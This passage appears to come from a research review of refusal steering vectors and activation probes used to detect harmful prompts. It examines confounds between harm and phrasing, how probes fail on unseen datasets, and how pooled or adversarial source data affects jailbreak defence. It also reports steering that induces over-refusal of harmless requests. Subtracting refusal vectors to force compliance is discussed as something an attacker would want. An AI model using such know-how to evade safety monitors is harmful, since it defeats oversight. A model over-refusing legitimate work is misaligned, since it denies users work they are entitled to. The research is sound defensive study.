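where $c$ is how harmful the request is and $s$ is how strongly it has some style, such as blunt commands. Every harmful source prompt has $c = 1$ and $s = 2$, and every harmless one has $c = 0$ and $s = 0$. The difference in means is $r = u + 2w$, and its cosine similarity with the harm direction is

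$$\cos(r, u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.447$$

Scaled to length one and used as a detector, this vector separates the source prompts perfectly, with harmful prompts scoring 2.236 and harmless ones scoring 0. But a harmless prompt in the old phrasing, at (0,2), scores 1.789, which is higher than the 0.447 for a harmful prompt in new phrasing, at (1,0).

More prompts of the same kind only reduce the noise in the vector and do not remove the $2w$ term. This resembles the plateau that Hao and colleagues found at around 80 examples.

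Balancing the phrasing does help. With $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ for the differences between the group averages,

$$r = \Delta c\, u + \Delta s\, w, \qquad \cos(r,u) = \frac{\Delta c}{\sqrt{\Delta c^2 + \Delta s^2}}$$

If half the prompts in each group use the old phrasing, the average $s$ is 1 in both groups, so $\Delta s = 0$ and the vector is exactly $u$. Partial balance gives a smaller improvement. If three quarters of the harmful prompts and one quarter of the harmless ones use the old phrasing, the cosine rises to 0.707. These calculations assume that a style shifts harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount. Researchers also can only balance the differences they know about.

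A confound impairs steering less than detection. Adding $u + 2w$ raises the harm component by 1 however the prompt is phrased, so it still pushes in the right direction. But the push has length 2.24 instead of 1, and the extra $2w$ may have unrelated effects or damage the text. The confound is a bigger problem for removal than for addition. Removal takes the source prompt from (1,2) to (0,0), as intended, but takes the harmful prompt in new phrasing from (1,0) to (0.8,−0.4), which keeps 80% of its harm component.

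### Probes that flag harmless text

The best-known evidence that wording can be mistaken for harm comes from probes. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, on last-layer activations at the last token. The activations came from seven chat models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

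They then trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on collections it hadn't seen. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent. HarmBench and AdvBench prompts are harmful and Dolly prompts are everyday instructions, so accuracy is the share of prompts the probe labelled harmful in the first two and harmless in Dolly.

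| Harmful prompts in training | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 | 79.2–87.6 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 | 89.0–95.2 |

A probe that had learned nothing useful might be expected to flag about half of the harmful prompts. These probes flagged far fewer, and one flagged none of HarmBench. Grammar may explain part of this, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench, AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless would produce this pattern, similar to the misranking in the two-direction example. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they ran several experiments on wording in general.

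They first replaced the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often single words and short word sequences (n-grams) occur in a prompt. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. So a probe's near-perfect score on such a test doesn't show whether it detects anything beyond vocabulary. Words like "bomb" are also legitimate evidence of harm.

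In the next experiment, GPT-4o kept the structure of each harmful prompt but replaced the dangerous words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The researchers trained probes on the original harmful prompts together with Alpaca or Dolly, and tested them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% to between 8% and 37%.

One of the paper's table captions says that the probes kept high accuracy on the cleaned prompts, but the table shows the opposite. The correct label for a cleaned prompt is harmless, so an accuracy of 8% means that the probe still flagged 92% of them as malicious.

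GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing their phrasing, to test whether sentence structure was responsible. The next table shows the share of harmless prompts flagged by probes trained with Alpaca, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless words, original structure | Harmless words, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
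| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Changing the structure removed nearly all the false alarms, which is strong evidence that these probes relied heavily on structure. They also responded to individual words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

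The experiments probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The paper doesn't report keeping the cleaned versions of training prompts out of the test, so many test prompts may be near-copies of text the probe had learned to flag. The cleaning was also crude. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to substitute words that sound or look similar, and gave the example of replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", which a user wouldn't write. They also paraphrased only the harmless versions. If the probes had still flagged paraphrased versions of the harmful originals, that would show they detect harm as well as structure.

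When asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, the three models in the table answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each collection, harmful or harmless. The models therefore had the information needed to recognise HarmBench prompts as harmful, but the probes failed to detect it in the activations.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, which makes it easy to confuse harm with a collection's style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails. The harmless prompts include real Enron emails.

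The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Fomin computed it in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random, so the probe trains on some prompts from every collection that appears in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the probe on all the collections except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection.

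| Model | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes score substantially lower on held-out collections than on the random split, but their average scores are still far from the collapse that Wang and colleagues reported. Results also vary widely between collections. With Llama, the probe recognised 90.8% of AdvBench when Fomin held that collection out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench when he held that one out, although both consist largely of plain harmful requests. When he held out both together, the share it recognised across the two fell from about 70% to about 45%. The probe's result on at least one of them therefore seems to depend partly on having the other in the training data.

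A probe can have a low detection rate even if it ranks prompts well. The probe in this test flags any prompt that scores above 0.5, but Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the collection. A probe might score most HarmBench prompts higher than harmless ones and still miss them because all its scores are low. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed boundary, so their probes might rank unfamiliar prompts better than the results of 0% to 30.5% suggest.

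Fomin also tested how well a classifier could tell the collections apart. Using Llama's last-layer activations, the classifier identified the correct collection out of 18 for 89.1% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so identifying one of these collections also reveals whether the prompt is malicious. This can't fully explain the gap between the two evaluations, because the gap was still 12.5 percentage points in accuracy among five collections that contain both kinds of prompt.

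To find features that depend on particular collections, Fomin trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features and looked at how each feature's weight changed when one collection was missing. With $w_j$ for the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ for its weight without collection $i$, the retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps about the same weight whichever collection is left out. One feature in Llama fell to 3% of its weight without a particular prompt-injection collection. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among Llama's 50 most heavily weighted features and 22 among Gemma's.

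Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. His results show only that the probes transfer worse than standard tests suggest and that the activations carry a lot of information about each prompt's source.

Fomin's results also cast doubt on the assumption in the two-direction example that harm and phrasing are at right angles. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best distinguished the collections from the activations. This lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one collection of injected emails to a loss of 34.4 points on attacks hidden in the output of software tools.

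If the harm and phrasing directions overlap, removing phrasing also removes some of the harm signal. For example, if the harm direction is (1,0) and the phrasing direction is (0.6,0.8), removing the phrasing component from the harm vector leaves (0.64,−0.48). This vector is a fifth shorter than the original and points about 37° away from it.

Fomin tried six other fixes, and none closed the gap. They included giving small collections more weight, balancing the classes, and training a representation from which a second network can't identify a prompt's collection. Across all seven fixes, the change ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Reweighting can't make a style equally common in both groups if it appears only in malicious prompts, which helps explain why it failed. Balancing the wording requires harmful and harmless prompts written in the same style, not just equal numbers of each.

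### Adding a question after the prompt

Changing where the probe reads the activations has helped more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, read the activation at the end of that instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply. The instruction is meant to bring the model's own judgement of the message into that activation.

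They compared several instructions of similar length. One stated an unrelated fact about the ocean, and another told the model to read the message carefully. A third asked it to classify the input as A or B, without saying what the letters meant, and a fourth asked whether the input was malicious or benign. The tests used 13 collections, nine of them with malicious prompts, and again held out one collection at a time. The table shows the average change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with no added instruction.

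| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking in Llama and Gemma, and the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. Qwen had less room to improve. The largest gains came on collections where the probe had done poorly. In Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUC on HarmBench from 80.9% to 91.1%.

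The meaningless labels did worse when David and Fomin allowed only 1% of harmless prompts to trigger a false alarm, which is closer to how a company would use a monitor. In Llama, the average share of attacks caught fell by 8.4 percentage points with the A-or-B instruction and rose by 19.6 with an instruction that named the real classes. Even with the real class names, the probe caught only 44.8% of HarmBench.

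David and Fomin offer the A-or-B result as a partial reply to Wang and colleagues. The A-or-B instruction contains no words connected with attacks, so the improvement can't come from trigger words in it. The instruction follows every prompt, harmful or harmless, so it can't itself be a confound. But the users' messages keep their original words and sentence structures, and the probe may still depend on them. David and Fomin acknowledge they have shown only that the probe transfers better, not that it detects harmfulness itself.

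### From probes to steering vectors

These probe results apply to steering only by analogy. A probe learns whichever combination of features best separates its training prompts, whereas a difference in means includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts, useful or not. A probe can also fail because of its threshold, which a steering vector doesn't have. Wording captured in a vector affects steering only if later layers respond to it. When Arditi and colleagues added vectors built from AdvBench and similar prompts to harmless Alpaca requests, the models refused, so those vectors must contain something that controls refusal, whatever else they contain.

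Most of Wang and colleagues' results come from the last layer, while researchers usually steer at middle layers. But probes trained on middle layers did about as poorly on new data. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful collection in training, middle-layer probes in three models recognised only 31.7% to 46.0% of AdvBench.

Averaging activations doesn't avoid the problem either. Fomin tested a detector that compares each prompt's activation with the average malicious and average harmless activations, accounting for how the activations vary. It was 76.0% accurate on held-out collections, compared with 81.8% for the trained probe, and it recognised 38.2% of HarmBench prompts.

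In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested Latent Guard on rewritten requests, some plainly reworded and others given persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers. Zhao and colleagues built this detector from the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and they take their harmfulness direction at the last instruction token. When Latent Guard used activations from that token, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked the requests better in all 15 models. Access to the model's activations therefore gave Latent Guard no advantage over a classifier that sees only the text, though this doesn't prove that Latent Guard responds only to wording.

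Detection was better at the last template token, where the best readings caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms. However, Mishra and colleagues found that this signal largely follows whether the particular model is about to refuse. That is mildly encouraging for steering, because a vector from the template tokens is supposed to control refusal. It also means that how much a vector depends on the wording of its source prompts may vary with the token researchers take it from, as its dependence on topic seems to.

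An appendix to *Prompted to Discriminate* contains the result most favourable to difference-in-means vectors. David and Fomin subtracted the average harmless activation from the average malicious one, leaving out one source of attacks, and then tested whether the resulting direction separated that source from harmless prompts. Without an added instruction, the AUC was 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen, but only 0.74 in Gemma, where the directions from different sources had an average cosine similarity of just 0.18. Adding an instruction raised Gemma's AUC to about 0.93, and the classification instructions raised the similarity to 0.90.

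A difference-in-means direction can carry over well to new sources of attacks, at least for detection, though how well depends on the model. The test is easier than it looks because it used the same harmless prompts for every source. A direction that mostly captured how those prompts differ from attacks in general would score well. The test also included no harmless prompts written like attacks, which would be harder to classify. David and Fomin didn't steer with the directions, so it isn't known whether building a vector from activations after such an instruction would make it a better defence.

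*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives direct evidence from a logic task that a confound can dominate a steering vector. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It never answered "contradiction", even when told that Alice is married to Bob and asked about the statement that Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between successes and failures. But succeeding on these questions meant answering "contradiction", so the vector could capture a preference for that answer instead of better reasoning.

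When the researchers applied the vector only to questions where "contradiction" was correct, accuracy reached 100%. On questions that the model already answered correctly, the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, as the model now called valid conclusions contradictions. A vector built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, did nearly as badly, at 44.2%.

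This case is extreme because the confound was the answer itself, and because Yuan and Vlachos steered at layer 13 of 16, close to the output, where a vector can easily favour particular words. Arditi and colleagues left out the last fifth of the layers for this reason. A vector that captures the style of AdvBench at a middle layer would probably do less damage. But the experiment shows that a confounded vector can get a perfect score on a test of the target problem. For refusal, the equivalent check is to steer on harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful source prompts, and on harmful prompts written in the style of the harmless ones.

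### How much signal is left after balancing

Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the answers across successes and failures, just as one would balance phrasing. Cleaning the vector afterwards is harder. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) points out that researchers who pick features by how much they differ between the two groups often pick irrelevant ones, such as punctuation.

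A drawback of balancing is that it makes the difference between the groups smaller. In the two-direction example, the vector shrinks from length $\sqrt{5}$ to length 1, while the noise in each activation stays the same. The error in the vector's direction depends on the noise relative to the vector's length, so a balanced set needs about five times as many prompts to give an equally precise direction. Once the set is balanced, adding prompts helps because it reduces noise around the right direction.

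Tests on matched prompts suggest that the remaining signal can be weak. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested whether detectors can identify scenarios that break a given rule, using a dataset designed to remove confounds. Existing detectors did little or no better than chance, and the best probe trained on that dataset reached an AUC of only 0.670. Breaking a rule isn't the same as being harmful, and it may be harder to detect. But Mishra and colleagues cite a similar result for harm, in which the AUC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts about the same topic.

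If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUC of 0.67 corresponds to a discriminability index $d'$ of about 0.6, so the two groups overlap heavily. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with such overlap were hard to steer. Some of the overlap may come from the probes and some from the prompts, since a harmful request and its harmless counterpart can differ by a single word. A vector from closely matched prompts may therefore point in a better direction but be less reliable than one from AdvBench and Alpaca, unless researchers use many more prompts or find a place in the model where the two groups separate more clearly.

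## Do more varied source prompts help?

If a steering vector picks up the topics and wording of its source prompts, the obvious remedy is to build it from more varied prompts. But "more varied" can mean four different changes:

- More examples of the same kind give a more precise average, but the benefit levels off at about 100.
- More topics make the vector depend less on any one kind of harm.
- More datasets also mix the writing styles of different authors, and usually bring in new topics too.
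- More attack formats put jailbroken prompts among the source prompts, so that the average includes some of what jailbreaks do to the activations.

Experiments often make several of these changes at once, so a good result doesn't show which of them helped.

### Seven datasets and one pool

The most detailed comparison of source datasets comes from *Genesis Steering*, an October preprint by Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026). They steered Tülu-3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two chat models built on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Only Tülu's fine-tuning data is public.

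The source prompts came from seven safety datasets that pair each prompt with a recorded response. For each dataset, the researchers took 128 prompts with a refusal and 128 with a helpful answer, and computed the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token. They scaled every vector to the same length and applied it at layer 16 to the last prompt token and every token of the reply.

They tested each vector in both directions. On harmful requests from HarmBench and from the StrongREJECT collection, they subtracted it to make the model comply. On harmless requests from XSTest, OR-Bench and Alpaca, they added it to make the model refuse. They call the resulting score steerability, but it isn't the slope that Tan and colleagues use. A vector "flips" a prompt if at least one of the tested strengths changes the response as intended without breaking the text. For each benchmark, the researchers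 take the share of prompts that the vector flips, leaving out those that already got the intended response without steering. With $R_{\text{harmful}}$ for the average of these shares over the harmful benchmarks and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ for the average over the harmless ones, the score is

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{harmful}} + R_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

For example, the vector built from all seven datasets flipped Tülu's response to 94.9% of the harmful requests and 99.7% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.973.

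| Source of the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of Tülu's data | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot | refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Whole pool | partly | 0.973 | 0.950 |
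| 128 + 128 random examples from the pool, average of ten draws | partly | 0.966 | 0.943 |

The pooled vector beats five of the seven single sources on Tülu and six on Llama, but it does not beat WildGuardMix on either model. The gap to WildGuardMix is small, at 0.017 on Tülu and 0.010 on Llama, and the Llama gap is about the size of the standard error.

The whole pool contains thousands of examples, so it differs from a single source in both the number of examples and the number of datasets. The random draws make a fairer comparison because they use 128 examples per group, the same number as a single source. They score only 0.007 below the whole pool on both models, so nearly all of the pool's advantage comes from mixing datasets.

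Part of that advantage comes from avoiding a bad source. The seven single sources average 0.919 on Tülu and 0.860 on Llama, well below the random draws. Excluding Do-Not-Answer raises the averages to 0.951 and 0.892, which removes most of the gap on Tülu but leaves a fair part of it on Llama. A developer who knew in advance that WildGuardMix was the best source wouldn't need to pool, but otherwise pooling is safer.

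Bodin and colleagues test single datasets and a mixture of all seven, but nothing in between, so their results don't show how many sources are enough. The number of datasets is also a crude measure of variety, because WildGuardMix, the best single source, already mixes plain harmful requests with jailbreaks and covers many kinds of harm.

### Why pooling lands near the top

Averaging explains why a pooled vector should beat most of its sources. In the rough model used earlier for harm topics, each vector is a shared part $c$ plus a separate part $d_k$ of length $\lVert d \rVert$. The average of $K$ such vectors keeps all of $c$, while the separate parts partly cancel:

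$$\cos(v_{\text{pool}}, c) = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2 / K}}$$

On Tülu, vectors from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.764. Under this model, a vector from one source is about 29° away from the shared part. Averaging two sources reduces the angle to about 21°, and averaging six to about 13°. The first few sources help most. More examples from the same source don't reduce the angle, because they all contain the same $d_k$.

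A single source's vector may be closer to $c$ than the average is if its source-specific part is small, as could be the case for WildGuardMix. Pooling also can't remove a quirk that all the sources share. If the harmful prompts in every dataset are blunter than the harmless ones, bluntness is part of $c$, and adding another such dataset won't remove it.

### How the pool is weighted

The calculation assumes that each source supplies the same share of both groups of prompts. Let source $k$ supply a share $p_k$ of the refused prompts, with mean activation $\mu_k^+$, and a share $q_k$ of the answered ones, with mean $\mu_k^-$. If $v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-$ is the vector from source $k$ alone, the pooled vector is

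$$v_{\text{pool}} = \sum_k p_k\, v_k + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, \mu_k^-$$

The first sum is the intended average. The second is a contrast between datasets, and it disappears only if the shares match. Otherwise, the pooled vector partly encodes which dataset a prompt came from, the confound pooling was meant to reduce.

Bodin and colleagues don't state how they weighted the pooled datasets. The number of examples per dataset suggests that every example counted equally. In that case, Do-Not-Answer would supply about 13% of the refused prompts but only 3% of the answered ones, and the two CoCoNot sets together would supply about 21% and 10%. The pooled vector did well anyway, so imbalances of this size seem tolerable. Weighting the datasets equally within each group might work slightly better.

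### One strength for every prompt

The steerability score is a best case, because it is calculated with a separate strength for each prompt. A developer usually has to choose one strength for all prompts, which makes the choice of source matter more. When the researchers subtracted the vectors from Tülu's activations at strength 6, the share of HarmBench requests the model answered ranged from 30% with the Do-Not-Answer vector to 80% with the WildGuardMix vector. The pooled vector reached 79%. The PKU-SafeRLHF vector reached only 48%, despite its fairly high steerability score of 0.929.

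Pooling looks best when the vectors are added to increase refusal, as a defence would do. At strength 6, Llama refused 79% of the Alpaca instructions with the pooled vector, an average of 75% with the random draws, and 70% with the best single source, HH-RLHF. These percentages come from 100 prompts, so the nine-point gap between the pooled vector and HH-RLHF could be chance.

A defender wouldn't want this result, though, because Alpaca instructions are harmless. Refusing them raises the steerability score, since it shows that the vector controls refusal, but in a defence it would be over-refusal. The other half of the score measures how well a vector makes the model comply with harmful requests, which an attacker would want. A high score therefore shows that a vector strongly controls refusal, but not that it can make a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

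In Tülu, the source of the prompts barely affected the half of the score for adding refusals. All seven vectors, including the one from Do-Not-Answer, flipped at least 99% of the harmless prompts to refusals at some strength. Tülu's overall scores therefore differ almost entirely because of the other half, which comes from subtracting the vectors on harmful requests. The source mattered more for adding refusals in Llama, where the share of harmless prompts flipped ranged from 81.7% for Do-Not-Answer to 98.3% for WildGuardMix.

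The harmful requests in these tests are all plain ones, without jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether a pooled vector transfers between jailbreak families. Some of the source datasets contain jailbroken prompts, but the researchers didn't measure the effect of those prompts.

### Matched answers as a source

Bodin and colleagues also built vectors from 393 refusal questions in the CAA collection, each paired with one refusing and one complying answer. Because both answers follow the same question, these pairs are about as closely matched as source data can be. The vectors still scored much lower than any of the seven others. Those built from activations at the answer letter scored 0.168 on Tülu, slightly below the 0.182 of a random direction. Those built from activations averaged over the whole answer scored 0.459 on Tülu but only 0.089 on Llama, where a random direction scored 0.083.

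HH-RLHF, the second-best source, has very loosely matched prompts. The refused prompts come from the dataset's harmlessness part and the answered ones from its helpfulness part, so the two groups differ in much besides refusal. Its high rank despite this fits the earlier point that a confound impairs steering less than detection. The ranking doesn't show that matching is harmful, since the CAA vectors also differ in format and in the tokens the activations come from.

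### The model's own training data

In the preprint, Bodin and colleagues mainly propose choosing source prompts by where they come from instead of by how varied they are. They suggest using examples from the model's own fine-tuning data, because those examples taught the model when to refuse. They call a steering vector built this way a genesis vector.

They support the idea with a proof about distance. Suppose a flat boundary separates the activations of requests that the model refuses from those of requests that it answers, and let $u$ be the direction perpendicular to it. An activation at distance $D$ from the boundary, pushed along some other direction $q$ of length one, has to travel

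$$|\delta| = \frac{D}{|u \cdot q|}$$

to reach it. If the vector is 60° away from the perpendicular, the cosine is 0.5 and the push has to be twice as long. The proof assumes that the activations on the fine-tuning data are spread symmetrically around their centre, like a stretched ball, and that $u$ lies along one of the ball's axes. Everything at right angles to $u$ then cancels when one averages over each group, so the difference in means points exactly along $u$ and gives the shortest route.

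The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, and the experiments provide little evidence that vectors built from Tülu's own fine-tuning data work at lower strengths. Among the HarmBench requests that flipped, the median lowest strength that worked on Tülu was 5 for all three datasets from that data, and 5 or 6 for the other four.

The three datasets from Tülu's fine-tuning data score higher on average than the other four, by about 0.066 on Tülu and 0.090 on Llama, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven. If Tülu's training on them caused the lead, the lead should be larger on Tülu than on Llama. A simpler explanation is that these datasets are good for steering almost any model of this kind, perhaps for the same reasons that Tülu's developers chose them for training. Most of the lead is also due to the low scores of one of the other four, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the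 lead shrinks to about 0.012 on Tülu and 0.039 on Llama.

On both Tülu and Llama, the CoCoNot refusals that Tülu's developers left out of the fine-tuning data worked as well as those they included. The CoCoNot vector was only half a genesis vector, because its answered prompts didn't come from that data. When the researchers took both the refusals and the answered prompts from the fine-tuning data, the score fell from 0.924 to 0.658 on Tülu and from 0.867 to 0.552 on Llama. Being in the training data is therefore not enough to make an example a good source.

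### Guessing which examples a model trained on

Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues tried to guess which examples a model had seen. They used membership inference, a family of methods that privacy researchers developed to test whether a text was in a model's training data. One method scores an example by how close its recorded response is to what the model would have written. The team ranked the pooled examples by such scores and built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked answers.

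On Tülu, selecting the examples helped slightly, if at all. The selected examples scored 0.974 to 0.979, compared with an average of 0.966 for the random draws. For the selection with the largest gain, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.001 to 0.029. One of the ten random draws scored 0.981, higher than any selection.

Selection made the results worse on Llama. The three selected vectors scored 0.885, 0.837 and 0.489, compared with 0.943 for the random draws. The lowest-ranked examples scored between 0.915 and 0.937, better than the highest-ranked ones.

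The worst of these vectors came from a selection that drew unevenly on the datasets for refusals and answers. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the refusals but 74 of the answers, and CoCoNot supplied 41 of the refusals but only 5 of the answers, so the vector also contrasted WildJailbreak with CoCoNot. Its cosine similarity with the whole pool's vector was only 0.646, while the random draws averaged 0.972. On 41% of the prompts, steering with it broke the text before it could flip the response. Some vectors from Tülu's selections also pointed well away from the pool's vector (the lowest similarity was 0.814) but steered normally, so a change of direction doesn't always make steering worse.

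The examples that looked most like training data were the most typical of their own dataset, so ranking them highest also reduced variety. On Llama, vectors built from the highest-ranked third of each dataset had average similarities of 0.55 to 0.69 across datasets, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for vectors built from the lowest-ranked third. Choosing the highest-ranked examples therefore keeps more of what is specific to each dataset, and pooling works by averaging that out.

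### One vector for each topic

Other researchers narrow the source prompts on purpose. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) builds a separate vector for each category of harm, so that an operator can restrict some subjects and allow others. In a crime game, for example, characters may need to discuss robbery but not child abuse. The vectors are also meant to produce safe answers instead of refusals.

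The harmful questions came from three of CatQA's 11 categories, and GPT-4 wrote a harmless question on the same topic for each one. The vector is the average attention output on the harmless questions minus the average on the harmful ones. The vector was added at one of four layers, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies were unsafe.

In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) then replaced the matched harmless questions with ordinary Alpaca instructions on unrelated subjects. This made the harmless prompts more varied but left the harmful ones unchanged. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to questions from the vector's own category, at the best settings found.

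| Model and category | No steering | Matched harmless questions | Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Llama 2 7B, hate, harassment and violence | 80 | 65 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, hate, harassment and violence | 92.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | 80 | 0 | 0 |

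The generic instructions did at least as well in every row and far better in two. They also damaged the text less. On a coherence scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, Llama 3's ratings fell from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0 with matched questions, but stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 with Alpaca instructions. On BeaverTails, where the harmless side was a general set of safe examples, steering also made replies safer but usually made the text worse.

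Ghosh and colleagues conclude that closely matched pairs may not be necessary, which would make vectors much easier to build. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for balancing harmful and harmless prompts in wording. Closely matched groups differ little, and with about 50 questions per category, noise can outweigh that difference. Alpaca instructions differ from harmful questions in many ways, which gives a longer vector. The researchers didn't scale the vectors to a common length, so a longer one also has a stronger effect at the same setting, although they tried several settings.

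The tests also included only harmful questions, so they couldn't detect the main disadvantage of a poorly matched vector, which is that it can change answers to harmless questions too. A vector that pushed every reply towards the bland style of an Alpaca answer would have scored well. Harmless questions written in the style of CatQA would show whether the vector changes only the answers to harmful questions.

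Neither study tested a vector on a category other than its own, so they don't show whether category vectors transfer. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the average of all the categories' harmfulness directions worked less well than the direction from the matching category but better than the worst of the others. A pooled steering vector may behave the same way. Using category vectors also requires identifying the topic of each request first, and a jailbreak may hide that topic.

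### Vectors built from attacks

Adding attack formats to the source data is the change most directly aimed at jailbreaks. AlphaSteer's results suggested that adding an attack family mainly helps against that same family. A study of models that accept images and text also suggests this, based on a comparison of source data from different formats against one kind of attack.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, defended such models against adversarial images, which are pictures whose pixels have been changed to make the model comply with a harmful request. Their method, ASTRA, builds its vector from 16 adversarial images. The model turns each image into visual tokens. The researchers masked random groups of these tokens, measured how each masking changed the probability of a reply beginning with "Sure", and fitted a linear model to find the 15 tokens that contributed most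 to that probability. The vector is the average activation with the full image minus the average with those tokens masked, so the two versions differ only in the part of the image most responsible for the jailbreak.

They compared this with two vectors built from text, one from refusal pairs (following Panickssery and colleagues) and one from written jailbreak templates (following Ball and colleagues). The table gives the range of attack success rates, in percent, on new adversarial images across four limits on how much the attacker could change the pixels.

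| Source of the vector | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.6–53.6 | 67.3–76.4 |
| Refusal pairs | 16.4–22.7 | 21.8–52.7 |
| Written jailbreak templates | 33.6–42.7 | 65.5–74.6 |
| Adversarial images (ASTRA) | 9.1–15.5 | 5.0–18.2 |

The vector built from written jailbreaks had almost no effect in Qwen2-VL. This limits how far we can generalize from the results of Ball and colleagues, whose jailbreak vectors stopped about a dozen other types of attack, all in text. The vector built from refusal pairs, which contained no attacks, still prevented more than half of the successful attacks in most settings. A vector for refusal itself may carry over to a new kind of attack better than a vector built from a different kind of jailbreak.

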